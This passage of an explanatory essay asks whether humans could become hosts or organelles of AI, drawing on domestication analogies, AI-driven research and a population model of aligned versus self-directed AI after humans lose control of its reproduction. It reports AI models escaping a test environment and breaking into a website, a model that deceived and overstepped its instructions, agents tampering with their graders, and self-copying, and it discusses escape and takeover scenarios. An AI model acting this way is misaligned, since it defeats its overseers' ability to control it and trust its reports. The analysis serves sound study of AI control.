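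In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related objection that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes a problem worse but leave out the feedback that limits it. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it, and even the expectation of powerful AI can set off a major conflict. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But it doesn't show that their resistance would succeed, and Jedlička says these reactions could lead to several outcomes.

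Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, humans would not be much like an organelle. The cell keeps its mitochondria because it needs them, but under gradual disempowerment, institutions would stop needing people while people still depended on them. The nearest case in biology is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria altogether. An argument that AI will make people useless therefore counts against the organelle claim, even though both imply that people will lose control.

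### What AI needs from people

AI systems run on physical equipment that people build, supply and repair. Automation has reached every part of this work, though very unevenly:

| What AI needs | What people still do | What machines already do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Build and repair power stations and lines, supply fuel, deal with emergencies | Software balances much of the supply and demand |
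| Chips | Mine and refine materials, build factories, service the machines in them | Robots carry silicon wafers around advanced factories, and AI helps to lay out circuits |
| Data centres | Put up the buildings, install computers, replace failed parts | Software shares out the work and moves it away from failed computers, and AI controls the cooling at some sites |
| Training data | Write, record and film new material, set tasks, judge answers | Models produce training examples and grade answers, and programs check mathematics and code |

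Automation has gone furthest in work that consists of handling information. A developer training a new model can replace some human writing with text from an older model, and some human judges with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. AI also does a growing part of AI research. An existing model doesn't need new data to keep running, although its knowledge goes out of date.

Physical work has proved harder to automate. As of late 2026, people still do most of the construction and repair, and general-purpose robots have not replaced the electricians, pipefitters and technicians who keep data centres running. Chip production is especially hard to automate because the machines that print the finest circuits come from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, which relies on specialised suppliers for its lenses, lasers and other parts. An AI system that ran its own data centre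 without people would still need that supply chain to replace worn-out chips, and any repair robots would also need factories and spare parts.

By the removal test, AI's dependence on people is clearly obligate today. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, power stations would begin to run out of fuel or shut down after faults that nobody repaired. Data centres would switch to backup generators until those ran out of fuel too. A site with its own solar panels and batteries might last much longer, until enough of its parts failed. The models' weights could survive in storage, but nothing would run them or train successors.

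### The two dependences compared

On present evidence, AI is much closer than humans to the position of a mitochondrion. AI can't keep running or leave successors without people, while people can live and have children without AI. The measured human losses from using AI are modest by comparison, and include lower marks after practice with a chatbot, less persistence with fractions and a disputed fall in one measure of doctors' performance.

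AI depends directly on people with particular skills, such as miners, chip engineers and power workers, and any one of them is usually replaceable. Most people contribute only indirectly, by buying things, paying taxes or writing something that ends up in training data. A society could therefore become deeply reliant on AI that depends on only a fairly small part of that society.

Human dependence on AI is shallow, but it could deepen quickly if institutions dismissed the people who knew how to work without AI. AI depends deeply on humans, though it would need them less if robots learned to build and repair power stations, factories and one another. The outcome for people would depend partly on which change came first. If institutions became unable to run without AI while AI still needed human labour, each side would need the other, as a cell and its mitochondria do. If AI stopped needing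 human labour first, people might still be able to live without AI, but they would have lost one of their main means of bargaining with whoever controlled it.

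## Does control over AI reproduction make humans the host?

The argument for humans as the host is that they control AI's reproduction, much as a cell controls how its mitochondria divide.

### Where people can stop a model

Developers can stop a model at several points before it reaches the public, and OpenAI did so repeatedly in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for its model Astra, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer while it tightened security, and restarted one of them on 28 August.

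A developer can also delay releasing a finished model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this in August because of Astra's hacking abilities. In June, its competitor Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for hacking.

The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October and then cancelled. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what people had asked it to do, without asking for further directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done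 without human help. OpenAI gave up a more capable product because it was too hard to control, much as a breeder might refuse to breed from a strong but vicious dog.

Governments have some of this power too. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict a general-purpose AI model's availability in the EU or withdraw it.

These powers have limits. A company can keep using a model it hasn't released, and can train its next model from the same weights or on text the unreleased model wrote, so a cancelled model could still leave successors. No one can reliably recall an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, because copies may be on thousands of private computers. Even a ban that stopped companies from selling the model wouldn't erase those copies.

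Only some humans make these decisions. The biologist Rob Brooks writes in *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) that AI bred in this way would serve humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine". Most people have little say in which models OpenAI releases, just as they have little say in how wheat is bred, though they have some influence as customers and voters.

### Evolution under a breeder's control

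Boudry and Friederich base their argument on an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He compares Darwinian populations on several scales, such as how accurately they copy themselves and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. Boudry and Friederich think AI is a long way from a typical case:

| Scale | Typical evolution in the wild | AI models |
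|---|---|---|
| Source of new traits | Random mutation and the mixing of genes | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of the changes | Mostly small | Sometimes large, including designs made from scratch |
| Lines of descent | Mostly from parent to offspring, though bacteria also swap genes | Tangled, because developers borrow from one another |
| What does the selecting | Surroundings that have no foresight | Developers, customers and regulators, who have some |

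The last row matters most to them. A population under human selection is still Darwinian, but it can evolve very different traits from a wild one. Wild animals that look after themselves tend to leave more offspring, but dog breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

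One definition of domestication depends on who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and go feral if they escape that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI models are more thoroughly domesticated than cats because people control how new models are made. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making altered copies of itself.

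A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. The danger would then come from what the breeder wanted.

Boudry and Friederich were answering a paper by Hendrycks, who fears that competition will push developers to accept dangerous AI. They point out that airlines compete too, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines that neglect safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the lawsuits that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate. Engineers know the main ways a nuclear reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, while AI could do harm in more ways than regulators can list in advance. Passengers also hear about every plane crash,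 whereas a subtle fault in a model might go unnoticed for months.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder from ecosystem scenarios, much as Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral AI. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses the examples in Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's 2026 paper. In the breeder cases, developers produce many versions of a prompt or model, test them and keep the best. Researchers have used such methods, called genetic algorithms, since the 1960s.

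Tierra was a simulated ecosystem in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody scored the programs or chose which ones survived. Over many generations, some evolved into parasites that exploited other programs, and others evolved to exploit the parasites. The researchers kept Tierra isolated, so the programs didn't spread to other computers.

The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. It selects an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests whether that version does anything new and useful. Müller and colleagues think this is getting closer to an ecosystem, partly because the agents become better at programming and so at improving themselves. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs and solving coding problems,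 and that scores on these tests largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right that people set the goal, but they don't inspect every agent that passes, so they control reproduction less closely than a farmer who picks each bull.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing five properties, which amount to these questions:

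1. Can the system make copies of itself or start new ones without help?
2. Do its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions?
3. Can it produce variation, for example by rewriting or retraining itself?
4. Does something such as profit, popularity or test scores decide which versions survive?
5. Can it act on the outside world through web browsers, rented computers or robots?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, code persists, varies and undergoes selection, but the agents do not reproduce by themselves in the wild. People could therefore lose some control over AI reproduction without losing all of it.

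### Whether selecting for intelligence weakens control

Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with domestic animals mainly because farmers and AI developers select for different things. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the problem. Farmers bred animals and plants for traits that were no help in escaping human control, such as coat colour or the taste of milk. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets people control other species. Each improvement in AI could therefore reduce people's advantage over it.

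Boudry answers with the example of chess programs. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and the best now easily beat any human player, but they are no harder to control than before. He thinks a drive to survive or dominate doesn't appear just because intelligence increases. Someone would have to program it, or it would have to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

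Chess programs show that a machine can far exceed people at one task and remain under control. But a chess program only chooses moves. It can't write software, send emails or persuade anyone, and getting better at chess doesn't help it learn to do those things. Developers select today's models for a much wider range of abilities, including those three. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful.

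The comparison with livestock is less unfavourable to Boudry than it first seems, though. Breeders selected for traits that affect control, such as docility, and the institute itself says that breeding has made domestic species more controllable. Sheepdogs are clever and obedient because shepherds bred them for both. Developers could select for both too, provided they can measure obedience as well as they measure ability.

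GPT-6.1 Astra gives each side some support. OpenAI found serious control problems in a model that was supposed to be better at working alone, as Müller and colleagues would expect. It then refused to release the model, as Boudry would expect. We can't tell from this case how many models with similar faults pass their tests.

### Many breeders with one pressure in common

Another objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competing companies all affect which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way, with thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners producing crops and breeds without a central plan. He adds that breeders with different tastes pull a species in different directions, which makes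 it less likely that AI everywhere will become selfish.

The fact that many different people breed AI models isn't evidence against humans being the host, either. Each *Paramecium* controls its own algae without any central control over all of them. But AI models pass between people far more freely than algae pass between *Paramecium*, and in Lynch and colleagues' model of symbiosis, helpful symbionts do best when they can't move between hosts. An AI model that serves one person badly can still spread to a million others, so users have to protect themselves by checking what they copy.

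Müller and colleagues also argue that selection continues after a developer releases a model. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour those good at hacking. Boudry accepts this but compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes as addictive as possible. The harm is real, but it comes from what people want, and the platforms and criminals are still breeders even if other people object.

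His point about different tastes is weaker, because breeders who want different things may still face the same pressure. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, demonstrated how this could matter. They set up small markets in which 20 AI agents did sums with five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. The experiment worked as follows:

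1. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.
2. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)
3. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it. The new agent's prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.
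4. Each market ran for 25 rounds, and the researchers repeated it ten times.

The agents never learned the rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, but when wrong answers cost money, their accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When only tokens cost money, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In a third set of runs, the researchers replaced agents at random and accuracy rose to 67%, though that rise could have been due to chance. Selection, rather than the researchers' changes to the prompts, therefore caused the fall in accuracy when only tokens cost money.

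An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round would lose 209 units each time and go bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 would lose 60 and survive until the 17th. But the model generally has to write out its working to get these sums right, so selection for short answers also produced wrong ones. By the end, prompts in this market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

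Almost everyone who runs AI has to pay for computing, so breeders with very different aims could push AI in the same direction without wanting the side effects. Boudry could reply that real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues agree that bad agents are less likely to succeed where someone checks their work, but people can't check many tasks or don't bother to. People could control which AI systems reproduce and still end up with traits that nobody chose.

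### Whether AI could steer its breeders

Müller and colleagues ask whether people or the plants were in control when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, the chemical that makes users high. These plants spread because they supplied something people craved. AI might spread the same way while people believe they are in charge.

Boudry considers this a misleading figure of speech. It is simpler to say that people like floppy ears and breed cocker spaniels for them than to say that the spaniels' genes use floppy ears to manipulate people. He argues that if AI influences people only as sugar does, it poses the familiar problem of addictive products.

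Plants can't change what they offer to suit a particular grower, but an AI assistant can. It can learn what pleases or persuades its user, and may help shape the standards by which the user judges it. The user can still switch to another assistant, so this is influence rather than control. But influence can matter a great deal even when the other partner carries out the reproduction, as with the bacterium *Wolbachia* in insects. People could keep the power to choose which AI systems have successors while AI increasingly influenced their choices.

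### What tests can miss

Breeders can select only for traits they can detect. Müller and colleagues argue that AI models already behave deceptively, making it harder to tell which are safe. Boudry doubts that this is deception in the usual sense, because language models learn from human writing and so produce deceptive text in situations where people would deceive.

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that an AI model already in use doesn't benefit from deception the way animals do. A moth whose wings mislead predators is more likely to survive and pass on its genes, but the model's future doesn't depend on fooling anyone. Developers also retrain models when they find deception, so a model caught deceiving is less likely to have similar successors.

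For a breeder, though, a model's motive matters less than whether the tests reveal its behaviour. A model that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards could pass whatever its motive. If developers choose successors partly by how highly users rate them, misleading answers that users like could also help a model leave successors, even if it had no aims.

In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because tests of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic". They mean that testers can observe what a model does but can't fully examine what produces the behaviour. Such tests can easily miss rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in every million uses, testers who try it 10,000 times have only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. At 100 million uses a day, the model would fail about 100 times a day.

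The reply also mentions a trade-off between a system's usefulness and ease of control. A developer can reduce the risk by limiting what a model may do, but this makes the model less useful to its customers.

Boudry answers that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years, people bred the dogs they liked without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already acknowledged that this could go wrong, for instance when breeding reactivated a dormant gene and made a variety of potato poisonous. Growers could discard such a variety after a few people fell ill, but a faulty AI model might be in use in millions of places before anyone noticed. However, a company that runs all the copies on its own computers can replace them far faster than farmers can replace a crop.

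Breeders can also test for the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study this with a mathematical model. Each generation faces one of two environments, and only the individuals prepared for that environment have offspring. Let p be the probability of one environment and f the share of the population prepared for it. The growth that the population loses in each generation, compared with the best possible, is

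R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The loss is zero if f equals p. Suppose 70% of years are wet and the rest are dry. The population grows fastest in the long run if 70% of its members are prepared for wet years. If a faulty test rewards an even split instead, p is 0.7, f is 0.5 and R is about 0.08. The population will typically end each generation about 8% smaller than it could have been.

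Lo and Zhao then let the individuals generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, as some AI agents now do. If the test is faulty, trying more variants only brings the population to the wrong target sooner. The population's test scores keep improving, but the real loss remains. Selection on real results can correct the mistake but may take a long time. A breeder who uses AI to speed up the search therefore needs better tests at an earlier stage.

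The reply of July 2026 also argues that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, since it could include the collapse of society. Boudry objects that too much caution also does harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because countries burned fossil fuels instead. He still supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves, and the statement from Szathmáry's institute calls for complete human control over AI reproduction. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon people might lose that control, and both treat current AI development as mostly a breeder scenario.

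### How a breeder differs from a host

The domestication argument is good evidence that humans are not organelles of AI today, because people decide which AI models have successors and AI has no such control over human reproduction. But controlling AI reproduction isn't enough to make humans the host.

A farmer decides which of her cows will breed, but they don't live in her body, and her children aren't born with cows inside them. If her family dies out, another farmer can take over the herd. People have much the same relationship with AI models. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it affected which model millions of people would use, but not what their children would biologically inherit from them.

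| | *Paramecium* and its algae | Farmers and wheat | Developers and AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the controlling side house the other? | Yes, inside its cell | No | Only in computers that it owns or rents |
| Does it control the other's numbers? | Yes | Yes | Largely, but not once it has published the weights |
| Do the two reproduce together? | Usually, as the algae pass to both daughter cells | No | No |
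| Can it do without the other? | In some strains | Yes, by growing another crop | Yes, by training another model |

Joint reproduction is the most important difference. Rainey's test for a merger requires children to inherit their parents' AI, and a breeder's control does not make that happen. Such control can even prevent inheritance, as when a company replaces everyone's assistant every few months.

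If children inherited their parents' AI, as under Rainey's imagined law, people could become hosts. A family that could also alter or replace its AI would have much the same control over it as *Paramecium* has over its algae. Open Forum distinguishes a symbiosis that would create a new kind of individual from AI that would evolve under human breeders.

Being a domesticator is therefore best understood as a third role, alongside host and organelle, and it is less secure than being a host. A mitochondrion can reach the next generation only through the cell, whatever the cell does, whereas AI models depend on people's decisions only as long as no other person or machine can copy and run them without those people's consent.

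## Could control over AI reproduction pass to AI?

People's control over AI reproduction today tells us little about a future merger, which would take many human generations, unless that control lasts.

Control over AI reproduction has three parts, which could pass to AI at different times. The first is the work of making a successor, such as writing code, running experiments and preparing data. The second is the choice of what counts as success, including the tests a model has to pass. The third is the power to cancel a model or switch it off. A dog breeder who hired someone to handle all the mating and rearing would still be the breeder as long as she chose which dogs to breed from and could stop.

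### How much of the work AI already does

AI does a large and growing share of the work of building new AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. But AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people.

By August, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company.

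Those are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't show how much difference the work makes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The size of the speedup is uncertain, since it falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

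People still do some of the most important work in training AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts entirely by itself, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. The share that Claude leads was still zero in February 2026, so the projection rests on a short trend. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks full automation is nearer than he had believed, but he expects that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

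### Who sets the tests and who can refuse

AI is weaker at deciding what counts as success than at completing well-defined tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

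People might give AI some control over AI reproduction before it is good at exercising that control. When one model grades another's answers during training, people write the grader's instructions, but the grader's tendencies also affect which answers the model being trained learns to give.

AI can also interfere with tests that people set. In a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them, according to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. An agent that can change its own score has some control over what counts as success, even if nobody intended that.

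People can still refuse, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Models have copied themselves in controlled tests, but the copies would need computers and electricity to last outside those tests.

Refusing depends on knowing when to refuse, and companies largely judge this for themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company that stops alone also gives its competitors a lead. Anthropic has called for a global mechanism for pausing, according to Stan's *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026).

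People could keep the formal power to reject new AI models, but that power could lose most of its value. Suppose a company's AI designs the next model, writes and runs the tests, and sends a manager a report recommending release. The manager can still say no, but everything she knows about the model comes from the AI that designed it.

### A model of humans and AI as two populations

*Coevolution and Coexistence*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who also wrote the paper on faulty tests, models what might happen after people lose control.

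The AI population consists of instances, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. Instances that inherit the same way of behaving form a lineage, much like the copies of one company's model family. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

Each instance is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned instance spends a share c of its resources on a service to humans, such as public health, while a self-directed instance spends all of them on making more instances. "Aligned" here refers only to an instance's behavior, whatever its aims. Lineages differ in f, the share of their instances that are aligned.

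In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves m offspring. But with probability p, a shock such as a hardware failure or an energy shortage hits every instance in the lineage at once, and they leave offspring only if something restores them. Humans can restore instances after a shock, and can reward them with extra resources in normal times. Lo and Zhao call both kinds of help reciprocation. People try to help only aligned instances but make mistakes, so an aligned instance gets help with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The average numbers of offspring are:

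| | Normal generation | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | m(1 − c + sB) | sh₁ + h₂ |
| Self-directed instance | m(1 + (1 − s)B) | (1 − s)h₁ + h₂ |

Here B is the reward as a share of m, h₁ is the number of offspring that human restoration makes possible, and h₂ is the number the lineage can produce by itself.

In this model, AI's need for humans favours aligned AI only if people help it more than they help its competitors. If aligned AI makes people healthier and better able to maintain computers, self-directed AI benefits from the maintenance too, without helping people itself.

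Rewards can provide that advantage. Natural selection favours lineages whose instances are all aligned if the extra reward, (2s − 1)B, at least offsets the loss from providing the service, c.

Without rewards, alignment can still pay as a kind of insurance. A lineage with some aligned instances grows a little more slowly in normal times, but people restore more of it after a shock. The share of aligned instances that grows fastest in the long run is

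f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h₂/h₁)/(2s − 1)

f* is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are common and the service takes few resources. The second is what aligned AI loses when people help self-directed AI by mistake. The third is what aligned AI loses when AI can restore itself and needs less human help.

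### One case before and after control ends

While people control AI reproduction, they can also penalise instances that they judge to be self-directed, for example by limiting how widely companies deploy them. Let π be the share of its offspring that a penalised instance loses, and ε the share of instances that people misjudge. Leaving out shocks and rewards for this period, Lo and Zhao give the growth per generation as:

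- Aligned: m(1 − c)(1 − επ)
- Self-directed: m[1 − (1 − ε)π]

In one example, the service uses a tenth of an instance's resources, people misjudge a tenth of instances, and the penalty is 0.3. Aligned AI then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 0.97m = 0.873m per generation, and self-directed AI by (1 − 0.27)m = 0.73m. If the two start equally common, after 20 generations there are about 36 aligned instances for every self-directed one.

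Decoupling comes next, when AI reproduction stops depending on human decisions and the penalties end. Suppose people offer no rewards and restore both kinds of AI equally often. Shocks now affect both kinds alike, but in a normal generation aligned AI grows by a factor of only 0.9m, while self-directed AI grows by a factor of m. After 34 normal generations the two are equally common again, and after 50 there are about five self-directed instances for every aligned one. The aligned majority would last between nine and 34 years, depending on the length of an AI generation.

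Harsher penalties before decoupling would not necessarily help. People sometimes penalise aligned AI by mistake, so a very high penalty can favour AI that only appears aligned or that avoids human control. With Lo and Zhao's figures for the disadvantages of these alternatives, aligned AI does best only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56.

What happens in the long run depends on how people treat AI after decoupling. Keep the cost of the service at a tenth, and suppose that a shock hits one AI generation in 20 and people offer no rewards. The formula for f* then gives:

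| Chance that an aligned instance gets human help (s) | AI's ability to restore itself, compared with humans' (h₂/h₁) | Aligned share that selection favours (f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 45% |
| 95% | One-fifth | 24% |
| 95% | One-half | 0% |
| 75% | None | 2.5% |
| 50% | None | 0% |

Alignment therefore survives decoupling only if people can still tell which AIs are aligned, direct their help to those AIs, and offer something AI can't easily provide for itself. Rewards would make this much easier. With s at 95%, a reward worth about 11% of an instance's normal offspring would be enough to favour full alignment.

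The share that people set while in control does not affect the final result, as long as a lineage with the share that selection favours still exists. If selection favours no alignment at all, the least aligned lineage takes over. People could therefore benefit from eliminating every fully self-directed lineage before decoupling, but new variation could bring one back.

If people start to help selectively before decoupling, aligned AI keeps its advantage as the penalties end. If they start later, aligned lineages become rarer and then have to recover.

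The decline in the share of AI that is aligned could be hard to notice. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which control had made nearly all AI aligned and people went on helping it selectively. Over the next 50 AI generations, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more, although it was heading for 48%, 38% or 20%, depending on the case. The population typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach those levels.

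### How the conditions could fail

AI lineages might invest in restoring themselves. In the model, selection favours this once it protects them more than spending the same resources on serving humans would, and alignment then disappears abruptly. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance in a larger population gets less help, so alignment becomes less useful.

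People might also stop choosing carefully which AI to help. Checking which AI is aligned takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the result, so people who skip the checking do better than those who do it. Lo and Zhao treat careful checking as an inherited trait, and such traits seem to change too slowly to matter much. But companies and countries face a similar temptation, and they can change their behaviour in months.

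Reliable AI could also weaken human control. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people keep the ability to manage without AI. These people have fewer offspring in normal times but survive when AI fails. If such a failure happens in 6% of human generations and independence reduces offspring by 30%, selection keeps 6/30, or 20%, of people independent. If a fully independent population could impose a penalty of 0.5, a population that is 20% independent could impose only 0.1, which is too little to favour aligned AI in the example above. When AI fails less often, selection keeps fewer people independent.

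Humans may also die out even if some AI is aligned. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned AI raises human population growth and self-directed AI lowers it. If the two effects are equally strong and keep growing as AI becomes more common, at least half of all AI must be aligned to prevent human decline, so the 24% in the table would not be enough. Humans would then die out if AI could also grow faster than the human population without human help.

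Chance can decide the outcome too. In one set of 1,000 simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI, which made alignment more valuable. All the runs started from the same point, but alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations in only 52% of them. In one successful run, AI suffered five shocks in the first human generation, which slowed its growth and gave people time, whereas it suffered only one in a run that ended badly.

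### What drives the results

Lo and Zhao's conclusions about human survival depend most on their assumption that self-directed AI harms people. They don't derive this harm from how people and AI would compete for land, energy or anything else. If the harm were small compared with the growth people could achieve without AI, humans could survive even if all AI were self-directed.

The insurance argument assumes that lineages can mix the two kinds of behaviour, but copies of one model may all act alike, especially if they work together. Selection would then favour either full alignment or none, and alignment could disappear even if AI were less capable of restoring itself.

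The model's numbers are also very uncertain. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values. With no rewards and AI unable to restore itself, selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 0.2 raised this to 36.4%. These percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows which values are realistic or has a record of the kind of shock the model describes. The comparison does suggest that steady rewards for useful AI would do much more good than selective repairs after rare disasters. Customers already provide something like this when they pay for models that serve them well, though they can also reward AI that harms other people.

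### Hendrycks's doubt about dependence

Hendrycks suggested in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people could make AI's propagation depend on them, but he doubted this would last. His account of competition offers a reason. In his hypothetical scenario, companies at first check their AI's work carefully. After months or years without needing to correct it, they drop the checks to save time and money. They give AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and control over other AI, and companies that hold back lose to competitors. AI becomes part of power grids and financial systems, which makes it harder to switch off. Once AI runs AI development, people lose much of their influence over what the next generation of AI is like.

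Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research fits this scenario, but the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does not. Hendrycks also imagines AI modifying itself hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Software can change that fast, but training a leading model takes a lot of computing power, which gives people more time to intervene than his scenario allows.

Hendrycks worries that dependence would not last, but in Lo and Zhao's model even complete dependence can fail to favour alignment. In the example with a shock in one generation out of 20, selection favours no alignment if s is below about 74%, even if AI can't restore itself at all. Keeping AI dependent would therefore protect people only if they also used that dependence to favour the right systems.

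### Proposals to gate replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose gating replication so that AI could reproduce only with human permission. This would directly protect humans' power to refuse, however much of the work AI did. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) similarly suggests that developers specify in advance who may copy a model, what its successors inherit and what resources a new copy may acquire.

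A rule requiring human approval for AI reproduction would have to distinguish between kinds of copying. Companies constantly start and stop copies of a model as demand changes, so a person could not sensibly approve each one. It would be more practical to require approval for a new version, a copy on computers outside the company's control, or a large increase in the number of copies. The rule would also have to cover every developer who could train a capable model, and it would come too late for models whose weights are already public.

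Human permission for AI to reproduce would mean little if people relied on AI's own tests and reports. People would need to check models independently, either themselves or with tools they had good reason to trust. These checks would cost money, so a company might skip them unless its competitors had to do them too.

If a gate on AI reproduction worked, people would control that reproduction much as the cell nucleus controls the division of mitochondria. But the nucleus doesn't review each division and can't be persuaded to allow one. People would have to keep choosing to maintain the gate, perhaps for centuries, while AI became more useful and more persuasive.

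### What humans would become if they lost control

Humans could lose control over AI reproduction without becoming an organelle. They would no longer decide which AI had successors, but that alone would not give AI control over which people had children.

The outcome would then depend largely on whether AI still needed people. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that relies entirely on human restoration can't drive humans to extinction. If it harms people, their numbers fall, they restore less AI after each shock, and the AI population collapses. People then recover, and the cycle can begin again. This resembles a parasite and its host more than an organelle and its cell, because the two populations rise and fall separately.

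AI that could repair and copy itself, and supply its own power and chips, might compete with people for land and energy. It could harm them without being hostile, as farmers harm wild animals by clearing a forest. This is the danger in the model's worst outcomes, where AI keeps growing as people die out.

Humans could also become dispensable without dying out. AI might take little that people need, or people might do well enough on their own to make up for the harm it causes. People would then live alongside AI much as sparrows live in cities, affected by decisions they have no part in.

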